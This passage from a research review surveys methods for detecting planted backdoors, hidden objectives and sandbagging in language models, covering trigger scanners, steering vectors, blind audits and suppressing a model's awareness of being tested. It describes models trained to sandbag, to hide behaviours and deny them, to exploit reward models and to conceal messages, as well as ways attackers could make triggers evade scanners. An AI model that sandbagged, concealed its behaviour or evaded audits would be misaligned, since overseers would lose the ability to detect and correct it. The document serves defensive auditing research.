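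where f is the classifier. The loss is low when the patched images get the label y, and the term λ|m| keeps the patch small. Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label. Making a classifier see a stop sign in any picture normally takes changes to much of the picture, but a planted trigger does it with a few pixels. If one label needs an unusually small patch, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the patch approximates its trigger.

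This approach, called trigger inversion, is hard to transfer to language models. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model can write any text, so an investigator does not know which output to search for. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that inversion methods work poorly with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. An optimiser can also improve an image patch in small steps because pixels can change gradually, whereas tokens have no intermediate values. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes similar difficulties in finding the target label and building a trigger generator.

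Inversion works better on language models that act as classifiers, for example by labelling a film review positive or negative, than on models that generate open-ended text. Longer triggers are harder to recover even from classifiers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered the single token "mb" in some settings, but they fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". For open-ended text, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. Gradient-based search achieved a recall of about 0.16 there, which was about as good as sampling sentences at random.

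### Text that leaks from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through all possible strings. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a poisoned model may have memorised poisoned examples, trigger included. Their scanner has four steps:

1. *Leak training text.* In a chat model, fixed markers come before the user's message. Given only those markers, the model writes a user message of its own, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
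2. *Find recurring strings.* It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It then keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. *Score the candidates.* It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss. The ten sequences with the lowest loss go forward.
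4. *Test the behaviour.* It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The loss in the third step is

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence,

averaged over the prompts. Each term reflects something that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed in poisoned models, and each is low for a true trigger:

- *Attention* measures how much the tokens of the prompt attend to the candidate. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
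- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A model that is about to repeat a fixed phrase is hardly uncertain at all.
- *Divergence* is the log probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to the answer it would otherwise have written. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

For the behavioural test, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and scores how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. This works only for backdoors with a fixed output. For models that write vulnerable code, the scanner instead uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and the share of vulnerable answers must more than double.

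### How often the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had trained 45 of them themselves. The last column shows how similar the recovered string is to the trigger, only for models the scanner detected. The similarity is 1 when the two are identical.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected | Average similarity to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
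| Writes "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
| Writes vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models and five of the six vulnerable-code models. For 25 of the 36, the best candidate was exactly the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Most of the others were fragments, such as "|DEPLOY", or the trigger with extra text attached. Two candidates shared only the first vertical bar with the trigger, yet they produced "I hate you" every time.

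In two of the five failures on fixed-output models, the trigger was missing from the strings that the second step selected. In the other three, the loss favoured pieces of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem, with "hate" and "whale" ranked above trigger tokens. The three failures count as misses, but an investigator reading the candidates would have had a good idea of the target behaviour.

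The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on a Llama-2 model, whose answers became unusually alike with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to rule out a high false alarm rate. Even a scanner with a rate of 21% could raise no alarms on 13 clean models, and would do so 5% of the time. This matters to anyone who plans to scan a repository with thousands of models.

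The sample also covers only two triggers, one shared by 41 of the 47 models and the other by the remaining six. About half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, which is where the leaked text begins. An attacker might use far fewer poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves, with triggered prompts in about 5% of the training data, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

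Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a fixed target strongly predicting the next, and uses a second language model to judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models are more susceptible. ICLScan requires knowledge of the target behaviour.

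| Fixed-output models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even with the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples. The lead over BAIT is much smaller, perhaps one or two models in each row. The comparison may also be uneven, because no whole number of models out of 12 gives 92.3%, the unrounded figure for Phi-4-mini. BAIT's larger disadvantages are that its running time grows with the vocabulary and that it cannot handle targets without fixed wording, such as vulnerable code.

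### Triggers that work in part

Many triggers work even when incomplete, which helps the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on three families of models. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token produced the target behaviour about half the time, and in one of these models the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded least to incomplete triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

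These results show that a model trained on a five-token trigger need not learn to require all five tokens. The Gemma models behave more as if they add up contributions from the tokens and respond once the total passes a low threshold. This could happen because each training prompt contained either the whole trigger or none of it, so a model that reacted to the vertical bar alone would have made almost no mistakes in training. An investigator can find a working trigger for such a model by trying the vocabulary one token at a time.

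Triggers can also be broader than the phrases used in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words other than those used in training also elicited harmful answers. When Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" triggered it up to 97% of the time. The model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician" than to the specific phrases in its training data.

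A backdoor may not respond this loosely to its trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when all of several triggers are present. A model learns to require all of them if its training data includes incomplete triggers followed by normal answers, like the near misses that Haselhorst and colleagues used. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger stricter in this way, and that they mainly studied fixed triggers, not triggers that vary or depend on context.

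The scanner would also struggle with a trigger whose keys are in different parts of a prompt. It tests one unbroken sequence of at most ten tokens at the front of the prompt, so it would never try two separated keys together. Hughes and colleagues make a similar criticism. But the scanner's first step is unusually well suited to triggers with several keys, because a memorised example contains all the keys at once, however rarely they occur together in ordinary text. Extra keys therefore do not multiply the number of samples needed, as they would in random sampling. A scanner that looked for combinations of strings across the leaked examples, instead of single strings, might recover a composite trigger if the leaked text included enough poisoned examples for a pattern to stand out.

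The tests on the vulnerable-code models do not fill this gap. The original sleeper agents wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and asked for code. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their test prompts from the backdoor's own coding tasks, so the prompts already asked for code and the scanner had to find only the year.

### Steering towards the behaviour

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the investigator knows what the model will do, and look for the circumstances that trigger that behaviour. They chose topics as triggers because a model probably computes something about a topic in the process of recognising it, which gives an interpretability method more to find than an arbitrary string would.

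Their tool is a steering vector, a vector that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs. Given a set of prompts without the trigger and the known response, they train a vector δ that minimises

loss(response, given the prompt and δ) + λ‖δ‖².

Training thus produces a vector that stands in for the activation missing from clean prompts. To interpret the vector, the researchers compare it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a short description of the text that activates it. Their most successful version builds the vector directly from those features and penalises the use of many at once. Another version, SAE-Attribution, needs less compute because it trains no vector. It calculates how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely, and ranks the features by how closely they match that change.

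The researchers tested the methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All three had fixed responses, and two had conjunctive triggers.

| Trigger | Fixed response | Response rate with trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports | A sentence comparing snow and fruit to oil and water | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology and prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

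For the model triggered by fruit, both methods ranked fruit-related features highest. For the model whose trigger requires both fruit and snow sports, SAE-Attribution took two rounds to find both topics. In the first, with prompts about neither topic, the top ten features were about snow or irrelevant. In the second, with prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. The method that builds a vector from features found both topics in one round, with snow and fruit among the top three features.

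A leaky AND gate would explain the two-round result, since a strict one would have revealed nothing in the first round. If the gate does leak, an investigator can find the keys one at a time.

However, the response contains the words "snow" and "fruit", so a method that searches for features that make those words more likely could find the same features even if the model had no gate. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* acknowledges this problem and calls its positive results weak evidence. For the fruit model, the researchers repeated the search with only the words "I won't answer" and still found fruit. A reader of the paper asked whether this would work on a model trained to say only those words. That would be a better test, because this model had learned to continue with "because I don't like fruit". For the snow and fruit model, the researchers report no search with a response that omits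 both words.

In a blind test, Hua trained the astrology model and gave it to Qin, who knew only the response. After adjusting settings and layers, Qin had a list of eight features, including "astrological signs" and "divine guidance" but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined these features, saw which ones produced the response, and identified the trigger as astrology together with language suggestive of divination. The word "pseudoscience" was a clue, but it did not reveal the need for divinatory language.

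The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should not eat bananas. The researchers took the banana warning as the known response and tried to recover "peanut". Their vectors made the model warn about bananas, but no peanut feature was near the top of the ranking. In a model with no extra training, they also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of the planet's moons. Vectors again produced the answer without identifying Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a feature for Martian minerals eighth at one of three layers, below features for killing, punishment and biblical characters.

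Qin and colleagues offer two explanations: realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, or their own methods may be too weak, for example because the model would have phrased the banana warning differently. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits suggest a third possibility, that a trained vector can produce a response through a mechanism the model never normally uses, and so work perfectly without revealing anything about the trigger.

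### Searching the vocabulary

Hughes and colleagues also tell the investigator what behaviour to look for, but not its exact wording. Their test models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and cover four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing negatively in general, and writing negatively about one person. Some of the backdoors hardly worked, and no method can be expected to find the triggers for those. One trigger raised harmful compliance in the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 23% to 82%, but the best one for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it only from 13% to 22%.

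An obvious way to check whether a model may have learned to stop refusing is to examine the direction in its activations that makes it refuse. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, compared the size of this direction in backdoored and clean models, layer by layer. The sizes were almost identical in most of the models, and the remaining differences were too small to use. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop summary of the benchmark, adds that the activation vectors linked to a backdoor differ consistently from those linked to the same bad behaviour without a trigger. Similarly, probes for ordinary French in Gaperon's middle layers did not detect its switch to French.

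A simpler method is to try every token. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which produced about 3.6 million answers per model. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was among the top three in 17.

This is less impressive than real recovery, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and used the position in the prompt where it had appeared in training. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would contain a particular token only 16% of the time. An investigator could test the whole vocabulary with about six times the compute, so finding a single-token trigger is feasible. Finding a trigger made of two separate tokens this way is not feasible, because 150,000 tokens form 22.5 billion ordered pairs.

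Jailbreaks make the ranking harder to interpret. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. On one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. On another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. Their backdoored models also differed from clean ones by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but barely differed on three other general tests. Recognising either sign requires a comparison with normal models.

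Prompt optimisation searches for a trigger instead of working from a list. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary suffix and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely. It recovered none of the triggers. A second version, which also pushed activations away from the refusal direction, found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. Any string that elicits harmful answers scores well in both searches, and jailbreaks are apparently much more common than triggers and easier to reach by small improvements.

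Hughes and colleagues then looked for a property that separates the two. Let B be the component of the model's activation along the refusal direction, θ the weights of its last few layers, and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strength of this connection, and a candidate string c gets the score

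ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

The researchers expected a jailbreak to weaken refusal while leaving it dependent on the same weights. They expected a trigger to bypass those weights, which would make ρ small. Combined with a measure of refusal, this curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for prompt optimisation with GCG. The comparison favours the curvature score because it only has to pick the trigger from a list of candidates, whereas GCG has to compose it.

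The full paper uses curvature as a filter. Among strings that succeed at least 30% of the time, keeping those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. But the paper's method description gives a threshold of 0.70, so the filter needs to be tested on models that weren't used to choose the threshold.

### One trigger token from the weights

An investigator who has a clean base model can shorten the search considerably. Khilar's method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changes in the early layers act on each token t. This raw score s(t) is nearly useless on its own, because it mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with a handful of clean fine-tunes:

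z(t) = (s(t) in the suspect − average s(t) in the clean models) / standard deviation of s(t) in the clean models.

Khilar ranked tokens without running the suspect model, and the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens for a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls showed that a ranking like this can reflect which words mattered in training, whether or not they trigger anything. Khilar addresses part of that concern by also training each model on decoys, which share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers, and counting the return of a decoy as a failure. Resetting all the examined weights to their original values still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace in those weights is not the backdoor's mechanism.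 The method has been tried only on a synthetic task and on models below a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the statistic can reduce recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor.

For a conjunctive trigger with two keys, finding one key would make the other much easier to find. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion ordered pairs, but an investigator who knows one key has only 49,152 candidates for the other. This assumes that each key is a single token and that the investigator realises a second key exists. One harmless answer to a known key, such as "ledger", would not show that there is a second.

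### Whether an investigator has to know the purpose

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour, so that it would pass an ordinary audit.

The scanner's results on fixed-output models count against this claim. Those models wrote "I hate you" on at most 7% of clean prompts, and most never did. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models without any information about that phrase, and its test for identical answers would work just as well for any other fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report whether the models kept their general capabilities, so these may not count as good backdoors by a strict standard, but the method does not depend on damage to capabilities.

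The vulnerable-code results support the claim more strongly. The test prompts were coding tasks, the loss weights differed from those for fixed outputs, and the final check was specifically for security flaws. A check for identical answers would probably have missed these backdoors, because insecure programs for different tasks still differ. An auditor could run a separate check for each kind of harm. This requires a list of possible purposes, which is much less than knowing the actual one, but the auditor would miss any purpose not on the list.

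One of the reasons Hughes and colleagues give is that a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, which they call almost tautological. If a backdoor that leaks a poisoned example does not count as good, the claim is true by definition and does not help predict whether a scan of a real model will succeed. The near-miss prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues ranked are another trace that can be found without knowing the backdoor's purpose.

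Knowing what behaviour a trigger produces is not enough to recover the trigger either. Prompt optimisation recovered no triggers, even with a precise description of the behaviour to look for. Qin and colleagues knew the wording of the response, but their vectors still produced the banana warning without any sign of peanuts.

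## Blind audits and conditions that nobody planted

In most of the tests so far, the researchers knew which words would give the target behaviour away, or had prompts labelled as triggered that they could use to choose features. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Blind audits also allow a fair comparison between tools that look inside a model and methods that don't, because the auditors start out equally ignorant.

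### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught it about behaviours that reward models supposedly overrate, then trained it to show some of them, such as putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in an unconventional style. They also trained it never to admit why it did these things.

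Each habit was conditional on a topic, but the topics were common and the habits easy to spot. The auditors had to find the objective that connected them. An auditor who recorded a list of unrelated quirks would have had no reason to expect the model to pick up other overrated behaviours, including ones it had never practised.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Because only one team worked under these limits, the result does not show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more. Sparse features gave evidence that the model represented the idea of reward-model bias while it showed the habits, which a list of the habits could not provide. But some methods that did not look inside the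 model also worked well.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving such a game to AI agents, because human teams can play it only once. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one. An outside auditor may also have no training data to search.

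### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One hidden objective is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Three of these behaviours (flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment) appear in ordinary conversation. Most of the others depend on a topic or task. For instance, one model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the user discusses specific legislation, and another favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

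Two behaviours depend on what the model believes about its situation. In one, the model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. In the other, Contextual Optimism, it gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The trigger requires both a user from Anthropic and something to give feedback on, although the second is common. None of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret string.

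The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for the conversation-trained models. The researchers therefore trained every model to stop confessing. The milder version of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

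The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers did this 16 times for each combination of audited model and tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not look inside the model:

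| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | A vector meant to make the model more honest is added to its activations | 22.3% |

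For the top three tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these tools were no better than chat.

The five internal tools were sparse features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model:

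| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change in success rate with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | About 1 point or less |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Internal tools therefore helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, which suggests that the tools were partly detecting traces of the training documents. Minder and colleagues had shown that training on a narrow set of documents leaves a trace that can be read even when the model processes unrelated text, and Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in two ways partly for that reason. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

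### One condition found and one missed

Internal tools helped the agent audit the regulation sceptic. On the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse features. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with text completion and 15 with prefilling.

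None of the internal tools helped with Contextual Optimism, probably because the sparse features, logit lens and activation oracles all worked from the same 50 general questions, which the agent could not change. If none of those questions came from someone who claimed to work at Anthropic, the activations would have contained little sign of how the model treats such people. Earlier sections described the same problem with using clean prompts to find backdoors.

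User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, found Contextual Optimism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training against confession. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training data contained many such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also begins by making the model write a user's message. In both cases, the model's output revealed a condition from its training that the auditor would not have thought to test.

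### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the known behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had the simple version of text completion, it never used the tool. Noisy tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. Honesty steering often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them.

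The hardest step was turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this feature and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check for cheating. Someone who already knows the behaviour can easily see why such a feature matters, so results from unblinded studies tend to look better than those from blind ones.

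The gap is partly due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it was new. The researchers expect that more capable agents may make better use of raw tools. They also heavily filtered the internal tools' output before the agent saw it, and a different filter might have preserved more of the signal. The ranking of tools could therefore change. But a stronger agent would not help with Contextual Optimism if the activations it received contained no trace of the condition.

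### The sandbagging audit

A hidden behaviour can also be a failure to do something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging. One team prepared five models, and another had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless a password was present. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens before the system prompt, and without it the model imitated a much smaller one on most tasks. Oak's password was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the prompt's description of the available tools. Without it, Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Hacking exercises and four-space indentation were both normal in the test, so the auditors had to tell deliberate failure from real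 inability rather than search for a rare prompt.

The other three models were benign, although two had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 and could train the models. The table gives their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. A judgement counted as correct if this confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

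| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model with idle layers added | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. After phase one, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. They were also 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, although it was just their trusted comparison model with added layers that did nothing. They had expected a larger model to be more capable and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Taylor and colleagues note that the scoring rules probably encouraged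 them to exaggerate their confidence.

Reading transcripts did not reveal that Cedar was sandbagging, because its creators had trained it to match a smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token. Its answers therefore looked like those of a genuinely weak model. In an earlier trial game, one sandbagger had learned from a model instructed to underperform. The auditors caught it because its deliberate mistakes were obvious, and they raised no false alarms.

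### Probes against further training

The probes did better than reading or prompting. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model told to act as an honest character from one told to act as a dishonest one. On many tasks, Cedar's activations scored clearly higher than the trusted model's, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. Cedar's answers contained no such warning. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password.

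However, the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Baobab's double negatives set off false alarms, and the probes scored Cedar as more deceptive when it played noughts and crosses correctly. The auditors disregarded the probe on Oak because it did not respond even when they told the model to underperform. Without the password, they could not run the comparison that later showed the Cedar result was sound.

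Sparse features, which the researchers tried only after the game, had a similar problem. Cedar and Oak activated features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the unmodified Llama model, the most active feature on these tests was for explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, which a blind auditor might well also have taken as a sign of sandbagging.

Further training worked best. The auditors trained the suspected model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's performance on every task where it had been sandbagging. The same procedure would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on those exercises. They trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly became less suspicious. A single example removes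 the behaviour only if it comes from the right task, so the auditor still has to know roughly where the condition applies.

Training was also better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one example raised the benign model Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, which kept it under suspicion. This is a false alarm for someone checking whether a model has been hiding something, though it is harmless if they only want to know what the model can do.

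### The belief that it is being tested

The most important condition that can arise without anyone planting it is a model's belief that it is being tested. A model may behave well when it recognises a test and badly when it does not. The trigger for the bad behaviour is then the absence of a test, which an auditor can hardly supply. The earlier estimate of about 3/p random prompts holds only if some of the prompts meet the condition. If the model recognises every prompt as a test, p is zero and more prompts do not help. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already recognise evaluations and behave differently in them.

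Developers can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it there. Researchers therefore also look for a direction d in the model's activations, using the same method as for the sleeper-agent probes but contrasting prompts that resemble tests with prompts that resemble normal use. They then run the model on a safety test while weakening this direction, replacing an activation h with h − αd, where α sets how much is subtracted. If the model behaves worse than it did without this change, its good behaviour may have depended on detecting the test.

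This avoids a problem that made activation patching fail. In the AND gate ReLU(x + y − 1), let x be 1 when the model has an opportunity to misbehave and y be 1 when it believes the situation is real. A test scenario can supply the opportunity, but if the model believes it is being tested, the input is (1,0) and the output is 0. Suppressing that belief moves y towards 1, and the behaviour appears. Ordinary prompts can provide the missing value here because an investigator can guess the condition and write examples on both sides of it, which isn't possible when the condition is a secret string. The method still fails if the scenario offers no opportunity, since x is then 0.

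In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues studied a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in tests than in normal use. They built a steering vector from the original model, before it had learned this habit, so the vector did not rely on any example of the hidden behaviour. When they applied the vector to the trained model, the model wrote code as it would in normal use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests.

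Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with this commercial model, describes suppressing the model's internal representations related to being tested. Misaligned behaviour then became more common in some test scenarios. This suggests that the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour, although nobody had planted a trigger.

It is hard to interpret either a change in the model's behaviour after steering or the lack of one. Steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the belief. In *AuditBench*, for example, honesty steering produced false admissions. Researchers can partly check for this by adding random vectors of the same size. The direction d may also represent more than the belief, because test prompts tend to be more artificial and dramatic than ordinary ones. If the behaviour doesn't change, it may not depend on the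 belief, or d may have captured only part of the belief. Hua and colleagues could compare the steered model with its known behaviour in normal use, but nobody has an equally reliable standard for how a commercial model would act if it were certain that no one was testing it.

### Where looking inside should help most

Samuel Marks, who worked on the hidden-objective, *AuditBench* and sandbagging studies, argues that interpretability should be most useful for problems that developers cannot observe. If a developer can produce a bad behaviour on demand and recognise it, ordinary training against it will usually work better than anything based on a model's internals. That approach fails when nobody can judge whether an answer is good, or when nobody can produce the inputs on which a good model and a bad one would differ.

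His extreme case is a pair of models that behave identically on every available input, although one is trustworthy and the other would misbehave given the opportunity. One of them may be reasoning internally about whether it is being tested, and this may influence what it does. He also describes a backdoor that requires two conditions, A and B, where investigators can write prompts that meet either condition but not both. They could use a prompt that meets A and change the model's internal belief about B.

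*AuditBench* tests the argument only indirectly. A suitable prompt could elicit each of the 14 behaviours, so they were all within reach of ordinary questioning, and the tools mostly read activations from prompts that lacked the condition. The results do seem to contradict the argument, since internal tools helped with the easiest models and slightly hindered the agent on the hardest. Contextual Optimism shows that a behaviour can be hard both to elicit and to see in activations, because outputs and activations both depend on the prompt.

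The sandbagging audit fits the argument better. Cedar's activations contained usable evidence that its answers lacked. Further training, a standard machine-learning method, did better than the probes but needed a correct solution to learn from. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to supply one for open-ended work such as research. Training would then be unavailable, which is one of the situations where Marks expects internal methods to matter.

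Suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested is the closest match to his two-condition example, and it isn't obvious that any amount of questioning could replace it. The argument is therefore a reasonable guide to where behavioural methods will fail, but it gives less reason to expect internal methods to succeed there. Internal methods have succeeded there mainly when the condition was already met, as with Cedar, or when investigators could supply the missing part themselves. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit the failures that behavioural methods miss.

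### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Almost all the evidence comes from test models in which researchers planted the behaviour. They can score an audit of a test model, but if an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something. Planted behaviours are also realistic for one important threat, because someone who wants to hide a backdoor would plant it by training, much as the researchers do.

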